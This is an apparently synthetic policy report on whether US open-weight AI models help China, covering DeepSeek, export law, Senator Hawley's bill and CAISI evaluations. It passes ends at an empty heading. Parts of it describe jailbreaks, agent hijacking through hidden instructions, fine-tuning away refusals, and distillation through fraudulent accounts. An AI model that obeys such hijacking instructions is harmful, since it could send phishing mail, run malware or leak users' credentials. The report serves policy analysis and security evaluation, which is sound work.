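# US national-security hawks after DeepSeek: do open-weight AI models help China?

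## DeepSeek's release and how US law treats published model weights

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can download, run and modify it. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and users reach it only through an app or a programming interface (API). In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that came close to the best closed American one. Politicians and analysts in Washington began to argue about whether American developers were helping China build AI by publishing their models' weights.

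In this report, national-security hawks are people who consider denying China AI capability more important than the benefits of open exchange with it. They think open-weight AI models help China, and a 2025 House committee report and a 2025 bill by Senator Josh Hawley set out their case. Their opponents think the United States needs strong open models of its own, because otherwise the rest of the world will build on Chinese ones.

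### What publishing the weights allows

A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and ends with a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts billions of them until the predictions improve. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes them as the parameters that encode what a model has learned. Anyone who has the weight files has the working model, though not necessarily the data used to train it. DeepSeek published its weights but not its training data.

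A user who has the weights can run the model on private hardware, where the developer can't see the questions or answers. The user can also train the model further, including to remove the refusals its developer built in. According to an analysis in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, an adversary can also study the weights to develop a competing system. Open weights have ordinary uses too. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*, points out that some regulated industries and government offices can hardly use closed models because of restrictions on their data, and that safety researchers use open weights to study how models work internally.

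Publishing model weights is permanent because people make copies. A developer can delete the original download page but cannot reach the files already on other people's machines or force a fix onto them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from this loss of control. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic switched off two of its closed models for every customer worldwide on the day a government order arrived, which DeepSeek could not do with its open models.

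### V3, R1 and the $5.5 million

DeepSeek began in May 2023 as a spinoff of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that already used large AI systems for trading. In December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose language model, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out long chains of reasoning to solve hard problems in mathematics, science or programming and receives a reward when its final answer is correct. OpenAI had shown a model of this type, o1, in September 2024 without documenting the method, and many observers assumed no foreign competitor would match it for years.

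DeepSeek took about four months to match or nearly match OpenAI's o1. By Ball's account, its R1 model did so on graduate-level science questions, an advanced mathematics competition and a programming benchmark, which no American laboratory other than OpenAI had publicly done yet. DeepSeek also published a detailed technical paper and smaller versions of the model that run on a good laptop. It charged about one twenty-seventh as much for use of the full model as OpenAI charged for o1.

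DeepSeek's own figure of about $5.5 million for training V3 got the most attention. The cost of turning V3 into R1 was unknown when Ball wrote. The V3 figure is a marginal cost, roughly what one more training run costs a company that already has the chips, data center and technical staff. It therefore doesn't measure the cost of catching up with OpenAI from scratch. Ball still found it impressive next to the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars he gives for American frontier models.

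By 26 January DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded on Apple's App Store, and the next day the share price of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell 17%. The alarm arose partly because the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and some observers had expected Chinese developers to be far behind by then. Commentators and policymakers asked whether the controls had failed, whether huge amounts of computing power still mattered, whether DeepSeek was an outlet for espionage or propaganda, and whether the United States had lost its lead.

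Ball answered no to all of these. DeepSeek had bought large numbers of Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips, which Nvidia designed to stay under the 2022 limits and could sell to China until the government tightened the rules in 2023. That makes R1 poor evidence about how the tighter rules would work. He also thought people misunderstood the purpose of the controls. In his view, the controls could never stop one company from reaching one benchmark score, but they could limit how much computing power China has for serving AI to millions of users.

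### Three different flows

The debate since then has often run together three movements of technology that have little to do with each other.

When an American developer publishes a model's weights, laboratories in China can get them without theft or smuggling. In January 2025 Meta was the only American company releasing frontier models this way, and Chinese laboratories could download its files as freely as American laboratories could.

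The outputs of closed American models reach China through distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer's model picks up some of the strong model's abilities this way. According to Ball, distillation works so well because a small model learns a body of data better from a larger model, which has already formed more sophisticated representations of it, than from the data itself. Developers routinely distill their own models, and DeepSeek's laptop-sized versions of R1 are distillations too.

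The dispute is over training on the outputs of another company's model without permission. V3's responses frequently identified it as a model made by OpenAI, and Ball concluded that there was a strong chance DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs. That inference is reasonable but not certain, because the web is full of text written by ChatGPT, and V3 could have learned to identify itself this way from scraped pages without DeepSeek ever querying OpenAI's models. In either case, DeepSeek would have obtained text but no weights.

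Americans can download Chinese open-weight models or rent them from a company that hosts them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and Sharma reports that, by independent measures, it is within one generation of the most advanced American models. An American firm can run Kimi K3 on American servers without sending any data to China, whereas DeepSeek's own app sends users' questions to DeepSeek.

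It is hard to say how many Americans use these models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, cite traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests along to many different models. Chinese open-weight models had under 2% of that traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. But the 61% figure isn't broken down by country and excludes customers who go directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, so it doesn't measure these models' share of the American market.

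A remedy for one flow may not affect the others. If Congress had barred Meta from publishing weights, DeepSeek could still have queried OpenAI's models, and Meta's files would still have been on Chinese servers even if OpenAI had caught and blocked every distiller. If Chinese models were banned from American offices, their developers would lose some users but no capability. The evidence also divides by flow. For instance, the tests that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran on DeepSeek's models bear mostly on the risk to people who use Chinese weights.

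### How export law treats published weights

An export control is a rule that forbids the transfer of goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons, or requires a license for it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes controls on commercial items that also have military uses, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. Under these regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export.

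Published material is not "subject to" the regulations. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination, for example through libraries, open conferences or public websites. A developer might therefore need a license to send unpublished weights privately to a firm in Shanghai, if some control covered those weights, but would not need one to post the same file publicly, even though the firm could then download it.

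The rules still cover some encryption software after publication, as well as files that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make the frame or receiver of certain firearms. Neither exception covers model weights, but both show that Commerce can keep a kind of published file under control when it thinks the danger is great enough. Congress considered going further in 2024 with the ENFORCE Act, which would have let Commerce ban the release of frontier open-weight models outright. By Ball's account, the Act nearly made it into the annual defense bill.

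On 13 January 2025, a week before R1 came out, the outgoing Biden administration announced its AI diffusion rule. Most of the rule concerned chips. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), it sorted countries into three tiers, with a presumption of denial for exports to the lowest tier, which included China. The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). Sending such weights to a broad set of countries would require authorization. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could move them without authorization, except to countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

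Open-weight models were exempt at any size. The Bureau also exempted every closed model less powerful than the most advanced open-weight one, even above the threshold. Restricting a model makes little sense when a better one is free, but under this exemption each strong open release would have shrunk the set of controlled closed models. The announcement did not limit this to American releases, so as worded, a good enough model from DeepSeek could have freed American closed weights for export.

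Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before that date the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a May 2026 decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule remained legally in effect while Commerce was operating as if it had been rescinded. The Bureau formally rescinded it only with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau's summary of the new rule covers chips, chip factories and the overseas data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies, but lists no control on model weights.

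### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

The first export control that the US government actually applied to AI models covered closed models. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a license for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to specific parties in China. The Anthropic letter was far broader, requiring a license before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access the company's two most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

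According to press reports, another American company had told officials about a jailbreak, a way to get a model to answer requests it is meant to refuse. The jailbreak gave access to the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. It could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

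Lawyers doubted that Commerce had the authority. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two changes in Commerce's approach. Commerce appeared to treat a model itself as controlled technology, whereas even the diffusion rule had covered only weights. It also treated use through an API as an export. But in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau had said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill then before Congress, would have granted power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought Commerce lacked it.

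The letter cited two legal grounds, one of which was a regulation against diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the worry about diversion had a factual basis but found no precedent for requiring a license for every foreigner in every country on that ground. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the directive exceeded the government's authority.

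The directive is no longer in force. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic said that Fable 5 would be available worldwide again the next day, DW reported. The controls had lasted eighteen days. Lutnick based the withdrawal on the Bureau's evaluation of the two models' current diversion risks. Because that evaluation concerned only those models, it leaves open whether Commerce could lawfully impose such controls again.

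The directive had an effect because Anthropic held the weights and could cut off access. If Anthropic had published them, Commerce would have faced the exemption for published technology, and Anthropic could not have stopped people from using the model. Requiring a license for API access does affect distillation, since it would also bar a Chinese developer from lawfully querying the model, but in this form it shut out every other foreign customer too.

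American export controls apply to what leaves the country, so they do not cover Chinese weights coming into the United States. By July 2026, both governments were considering other measures. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) judged it certain that the Trump administration would put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to those companies. He wrote that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models.

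## The case that American openness helps China: the House report and Hawley's bill

Training a large model takes thousands of advanced chips, and the United States restricts the sale of those chips to China. The hawks argue that publishing a model's weights gives away the result of that computing. A Chinese laboratory that downloads an American model skips the most expensive step and needs far fewer chips to adapt it. China's military can do the same even if the license forbids it, because the developer can't see who is running the model. A laboratory can also distill the model, which means using its output to train other models. OpenAI can close the accounts of customers it catches distilling its models, but nobody needs an account to run a downloaded model.

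A country in that position may prefer to follow rather than lead. Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, argued in an interview with Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that China gains by staying six to 12 months behind, copying American models for 5 to 10% of the cost, and saving its money for a later sprint. He was talking about closed models, but copying an open one costs even less.

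How much this matters depends on whether the American file is better than what Chinese laboratories already have.

### What Chinese researchers did with Llama

In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a model for gathering intelligence and answering military questions. They had built it on Llama 2 13B, one of Meta's open-weight models, Reuters reported that November (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). Two of the three institutions behind the paper belong to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers fine-tuned Llama, training it further on a small dataset of 100,000 military dialogue records. They wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they measured performance or whether anyone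 was using ChatBIT.

Pomfret and Pang found other cases. Two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, which Washington has designated as tied to the PLA, described using Llama 2 to train jamming strategies for airborne electronic warfare. Another paper covered its use in "intelligence policing".

Meta's license prohibited military use, and the company called any use by the PLA unauthorized, but it could do little to enforce the ban. It also told Gizmodo that a "single, and outdated, version" of Llama was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI and Chinese companies were releasing open models just as fast. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records a drop in the ocean next to the trillions of tokens (word fragments) that go into most models. Her comparison partly supports the hawks' case, because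 ChatBIT's makers could manage with so little data only because Meta had already done the large-scale training.

Kyle Miller, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, raised a better objection: ChatBIT was a simple question-and-answer bot, and he saw no sign that it would be very useful to a military, especially since newer Chinese models were better than the Llama model it used, Mobile World Live reported. If he is right, the PLA would have lost little without Llama. The papers don't show that the PLA gained an ability it would otherwise have lacked, but they do show that Chinese military researchers will use American weights when they can get them, which is a reason to worry about more capable releases.

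The evidence that Llama helped DeepSeek is weaker. On 9 April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook (now Meta), testified before Senator Hawley's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism. She said that Llama "has contributed significantly to Chinese advances in AI technologies like DeepSeek". She also drew "a straight line" from briefings Meta gave Chinese officials from 2015 onward to the military use of Llama. Her written testimony contains no evidence for either claim. She joined the company in 2011 and left after nearly seven years, well before Meta released the first Llama in 2023.

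Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims", according to CBS News' *Meta whistleblower tells senators Facebook worked "hand in glove" with Chinese government*. Meta also said it does not operate its services in China today. That doesn't answer the point about Llama, because running a downloaded model doesn't require Meta's services.

The one concrete link between American open models and DeepSeek is Meta's Llama. DeepSeek made two of the small models it released alongside R1 by training Llama models on R1's answers, so Meta's weights saved it some work. But DeepSeek built R1 itself from V3, its own model.

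### What "DeepSeek Unmasked" found

A week after that hearing, the House Select Committee on China, which has investigated China's challenge to American power since 2023, published *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, released it together. The report's four findings cover user data, censorship, distillation and chips, and the evidence for them is uneven.

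The Select Committee found that DeepSeek sends Americans' chat histories, device details and typing patterns to China, where the law can compel companies to share data with the state. DeepSeek's privacy policy supports the main points of this finding. The Select Committee also reported that the security firm Feroot had found code in DeepSeek's login page linked to China Mobile, a state-owned telecom company, but conceded that the extent of data transmission was unconfirmed. These findings concern DeepSeek's app and website, not the downloaded weights.

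The censorship finding relies on a test by the software company Promptfoo, in which DeepSeek censored 1,156 of 1,360 sensitive questions. The Select Committee reported that DeepSeek altered or suppressed its answers on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases. Its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), gave the figure as "more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses", without limiting it to sensitive topics. The Select Committee described both a filter that erases answers in the app and a bias in the model itself, but only the bias comes with the downloaded weights.

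The Select Committee was more careful about chips. It wrote that DeepSeek's model "appears to be" powered by advanced Nvidia chips and "reportedly" uses tens of thousands that need a license for export to China. Its numbers come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 60,000 Nvidia chips. Some 40,000 of these were H800s and H20s, which Nvidia designed to stay within the export limits of their time, so the total isn't a count of smuggled chips. There was also some evidence of smuggling. Singapore had charged three people over chip shipments that the Select Committee linked to DeepSeek, and the Commerce Department was investigating.

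The Select Committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had distilled American models, the finding that matters most for the argument that China is copying American AI. It said DeepSeek staff hid their identities by using aliases, buying dozens of accounts and paying through international banking channels. American AI executives told the Select Committee they had "high confidence" in this. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had circumvented its guardrails to extract reasoning outputs, and had used its models to grade answers and filter training data.

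This is better evidence than V3's habit of identifying itself as an OpenAI model, because OpenAI can examine its own account records. But OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, and outsiders can't check its claim because its letter is in the Select Committee's files. The Select Committee also varies its wording, calling the distillation "potential" in the section heading and unlawful in the summary. Moolenaar told the press "we now know" that DeepSeek exploited American models. But the violation the Select Committee describes is a breach of OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its outputs to develop competing models.

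The only passage in *DeepSeek Unmasked* about open-weight models helping DeepSeek also comes from OpenAI's letter. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek "likely also used leading open-source AI models" to produce good synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model. OpenAI did not name the models, which could have been Chinese ones such as Alibaba's Qwen. It also could not have seen this use in its own records, because DeepSeek would have run the models on DeepSeek's machines. The claim is plausible, but it is weak support for restricting American releases.

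The Select Committee did not recommend any such restriction. Several of its proposals do concern models:

- **Remote access.** It called for controls on remote access to data centers and to models trained on American chips. Such controls could stop a company from serving a model to Chinese customers. They would do nothing about a model that a Chinese laboratory has already downloaded.
- **Capability-based definitions.** It wanted Commerce to describe models of national-security significance by what they can do, for example help create weapons, as well as by training computation. A later rule could use such a definition to restrict weights, but Commerce would still have to deal with the exemption for published technology.
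- **Federal procurement.** It proposed banning the government from buying Chinese models or using them on its devices. The stated reason was China's strategy of winning market share with cheap open models.

It also asked for security standards to protect frontier developers from distillation and theft. Its second set of recommendations, on avoiding "strategic surprise", covered monitoring Chinese progress, military planning and the Pentagon's role in export decisions. None of these recommendations would limit what American developers publish.

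### What Hawley's bill would prohibit

Senator Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had already gone much further by introducing the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (S. 321) on 29 January 2025, nine days after R1 came out. In his office's press release, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), he argued that "every dollar and gig of data that flows into Chinese AI" would eventually be used against the United States.

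| Provision | What it would prohibit | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Import ban, section 3(a) | Importing AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after enactment | Those of the Export Control Reform Act, up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for willful violations, with civil penalties for others |
| Export ban, section 3(b) | Exporting or re-exporting AI technology or intellectual property to China, or transferring it within China, from the same date | Same as for the import ban |
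| Research offense, section 4 | Intentionally doing AI research or development in China, or for or with a Chinese university, company or state body | Fines of up to $100 million for organizations and $1 million for individuals, loss of federal contracts and grants, and five years without federal funding |
| Transfer offense, section 4 | Intentionally transferring information relating to AI research within China, or directly to or from China or one of those bodies | Same as for the research offense |
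| Financing ban, section 5 | Knowingly investing in or lending to Chinese AI companies that assist China's military-civil fusion strategy or surveillance, or that are implicated in human rights abuses, starting one year after enactment | Those of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act |

The research and transfer offenses apply to "United States persons", a term that includes permanent residents. The bill would add these offenses to the list of aggravated felonies in immigration law, so a permanent resident who collaborated with a Chinese university on a machine-learning paper could face deportation. The financing ban is narrower, because it doesn't cover a Chinese company merely for doing AI research. However, section 5 applies to a "Chinese entity of concern", and the chapter that should define this term defines only "entity of concern".

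The definition of AI includes any software that uses computation to "make or aid decisions" or "collect data", so read literally it covers a spreadsheet.

The bill has not moved since the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup, a site that tracks legislation. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### An American who downloads R1, and a laboratory that posts weights

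Suppose the bill had become law and an American student downloaded R1. The weights are software that a company developed in China, so the import ban would cover them if downloading counts as "importation", which the bill does not define. If the student downloads the file from a server in China, it crosses the border and can reasonably be called an import. If the server is in Virginia, the file was already in the country, and whoever first copied it there looks more like the importer.

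The bill would not ban owning or running R1, so someone who downloaded it before the ban took effect would probably be safe. It's unclear whether R1 would still count as a Chinese product after an American company retrained it. The Commerce Department would have to write regulations within 90 days of enactment, and those might settle such questions. Only someone who broke the ban willfully would risk prison.

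Hawley's bill uses the Export Control Reform Act's definition of "export", which includes sending an item out of the United States in any manner. Berkeley researchers Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie conclude in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (2025) that a Chinese download of publicly shared code would count as an export, and they therefore expect the bill to make open publication nearly impossible. Just Security also interprets the export ban as covering open models.

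That is the most natural reading, but it isn't certain. The exemption for published technology is in Commerce's regulations, and the bill neither repeats nor repeals it. Commerce might carry the exemption over into its new rules, which would leave public posting legal, or decide that the bill's ban, which has no exceptions, overrides it. The bill also doesn't specify whether the exporter is the laboratory that posted the file or the company that downloaded it. The transfer offense would be harder to apply to a file posted for the whole world, because it requires an intentional transfer "directly" to China or a Chinese entity.

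A laboratory's lawyers would not accept this much uncertainty with prison sentences at stake, so the bill could stop American open-weight releases even if a court would eventually have allowed them.

### Whether a ban would work, and what it would cost

Gupta and Reddie object mainly to the damage the bill would do at home. Chinese engineers have contributed code to PyTorch, the most popular software library for building neural networks, and to vLLM, which runs language models efficiently. American companies would have to make sure that the software they brought in contained no Chinese AI work, and they already struggle to trace the origins of their code. Research would suffer as well. By their count, 19% of American AI publications have a Chinese co-author, while 10% of Chinese ones have an American co-author. They infer that Americans seek out Chinese collaborators more than Chinese researchers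 seek out Americans, though the gap could also exist because China publishes more papers.

They also worry about the software world splitting in two. China is investing in MindSpore, its own alternative to PyTorch, and has tuned it for Huawei's chips. If MindSpore's engineers had worked on PyTorch instead, everyone could have used their improvements. A hawk can reply that the split is coming anyway. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for AI hardware and software that China completely controls, as the House Select Committee on China noted in a later report. On this view, American openness won't keep China from separating and only makes it easier. That is a fair reply about PyTorch's future, but starting 180 days after the bill's enactment, companies that rely on shared software still could not import new versions containing Chinese code.

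People also disagree about whether anyone can control public files. William Hannas, the lead analyst at Miller's center in Georgetown, told Pomfret and Pang that he saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar". Just Security's analysis adds that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, and that Chinese users could get around the checks through theft or intermediaries, as they already do with chips.

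Hawks often answer that leaky controls still slow an opponent down. That argument is stronger for chips than for weights. Smugglers have to move each chip separately, and each chip serves a single buyer, whereas one person who gets a weight file past the checks can copy it for everybody. A control on weights would therefore have to stop publication altogether, which would also deny the model to American universities and small companies. Hawks who accept that consequence have a coherent position, because private weights can be guarded. Their position makes most sense for a model with dangerous abilities that no other open model has. If a Chinese model of similar quality is already free, keeping the American one private denies China very little.

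A ban on publication would raise free-speech issues, which Gupta and Reddie do not discuss. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules for encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Whether weights qualify is less clear, since people run them rather than read them. The court also accepted that what code does can justify regulating it, and hawks could use that to defend a ban on weights. The bill's transfer offense is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because it covers "information relating to research". That could include a conference talk or an emailed draft, both of which are clearly speech.

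### The turn to closed models in 2026

By 2026 the hawks in Congress were focusing on the outputs of closed models. The Select Committee's next major report on Chinese AI, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), argued that China could not field a competitive AI industry without Western supply. It listed imported chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, American chips that Chinese companies rent through foreign cloud services, and capabilities taken from American AI laboratories, but it did not list published American weights.

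The section on models is about distillation. Anthropic had disclosed campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax involving over 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google had reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its Gemini models' reasoning abilities, although it did not attribute all such attacks to China. The House Select Committee on China also described a market of resellers. One of them, CloseAI, advertised "model distillation training" and counted Alibaba, Tencent and Peking University among its customers. The Select Committee wanted the government to treat this conduct as industrial espionage, but acknowledged that some of what it called stealing falls into gaps in existing law.

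Moolenaar also co-sponsored the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April 2026. The bill would have the State Department publish a list of foreign entities that carry out "model extraction attacks". The Commerce Department would consider those entities for the Entity List, and the president could freeze their American assets. FDD Action (2026), a hawkish advocacy group, supports the bill because distillation lets Chinese companies get around the chip controls. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week after its introduction, according to Congress Docket. It was still not law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

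H.R. 8283 protects only closed models. A Chinese laboratory that downloaded an American open-weight model and trained on its outputs would not be committing an extraction attack, even if the model's license forbade such training. An American developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the bill's protection for that model but breaks no rule.

The distillation campaigns suggest that American open weights are less useful to China than the closed models. Chinese laboratories would have little reason to run thousands of fraudulent accounts if they could download equally good models for free. The hawks' argument about openness is therefore weak for the models American companies have published so far, though the sponsors may still think open releases are harmful. The argument would be much stronger if one of those companies published the weights of its best model.

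## What the government's tests of Chinese models found

The House Select Committee relied on other people's tests of DeepSeek. In July 2025 President Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI, the government's own testing center, to evaluate advanced Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI reported on DeepSeek that September and has tested several other Chinese models since. The tests show the risks to users and roughly how far China is behind.

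### The September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models were R1, R1-0528 (an update to R1) and V3.1. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of these four, only gpt-oss has open weights. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

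The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model performed about as well as V3.1 across 13 benchmarks and cost 35% less to use on average.

The security results were much worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow such instructions. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. R1-0528 also answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

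DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. Downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. R1 only came out that month, so the growth started from a low base and doesn't show how many people use the models.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That goes beyond the evidence, because CAISI had tested only one Chinese company's models. Weslan Hansen (2025), a reporter at the trade publication MeriTalk, pointed out that CAISI had also left out xAI's Grok, an American model known to have generated misinformation and hateful language. Including Grok might have made the American average look worse.

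### Which faults come from the weights

*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them itself instead of using DeepSeek's own service. The hijacking and jailbreaking results therefore apply to an American company that runs the model on its own servers, while the Select Committee's findings about user data going to China do not. CAISI's key findings do not include a hidden backdoor in the weights, although NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses CAISI's new name, lists backdoors among the things the center should look for.

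It is harder to tell whether DeepSeek's faults come from being Chinese or from being open. A comparison with gpt-oss, an open American model, would help. But NIST's announcement groups the American models' security results together, so it doesn't show how gpt-oss did on hijacking or jailbreaking.

In December 2025 CAISI separately published capability scores for eight of the benchmarks, in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored higher than DeepSeek's V3.1 on both cybersecurity tests, by 42% to 37% and 50% to 40%. It scored lower on the other six, including a software engineering test (43% to 55%) and graduate-level science questions (71% to 79%). Lutnick's claim that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" was therefore true in comparison with the best closed American models, but not with gpt-oss.

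A later test suggests that poor resistance to hijacking is more a problem with DeepSeek's models than with Chinese models in general. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, also called Zhipu. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models in the test, but not as long as the closed American ones.

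Anyone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing requests, so CAISI treats its jailbreaking rates as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse an open model. The same would apply to American open models such as gpt-oss. CAISI also tested the closed American models with their developers' extra filters, and the Chinese models without any, as a user who downloaded the weights would get them. That is a fair comparison of what users receive, but part of the American advantage may come from the filters, and a company that hosts GLM-5.2 could add its own.

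The models' political bias does seem to come from their Chinese origin, but it varies with the language of the prompt. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. The model was minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic.

### DeepSeek V4 and the eight-month estimate

In May 2026 CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. The center ran nine benchmarks:

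| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 32% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 73% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 78% | 41% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 87% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 79% | – | 63% | 46% |
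| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 90% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 92% | 94% | 96% |
| Combined ability score | 1260 | 749 | 999 | 800 |

The combined score comes from item response theory, a method for grading exams whose questions vary in difficulty. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, weighting its five subject areas equally. On the scale in the table, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than 12 times V4's.

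CAISI used V4's score to estimate its lag by finding an American model of about the same ability. That model was GPT-5, released about eight months before V4. According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

Both results can be right about the tests they used. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and on FrontierScience, but did much worse on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the cybersecurity test. The questions in PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 aren't public, so developers can't easily train a model on them, and V4's weak scores there are a reason to distrust the two-month figure. The scores could also mean that V4 is weaker at those kinds of work. CAISI said it had committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance, which answers the suspicion that a government agency might pick tests that make a Chinese model look bad.

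The 2025 finding on cost no longer held. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and hacking

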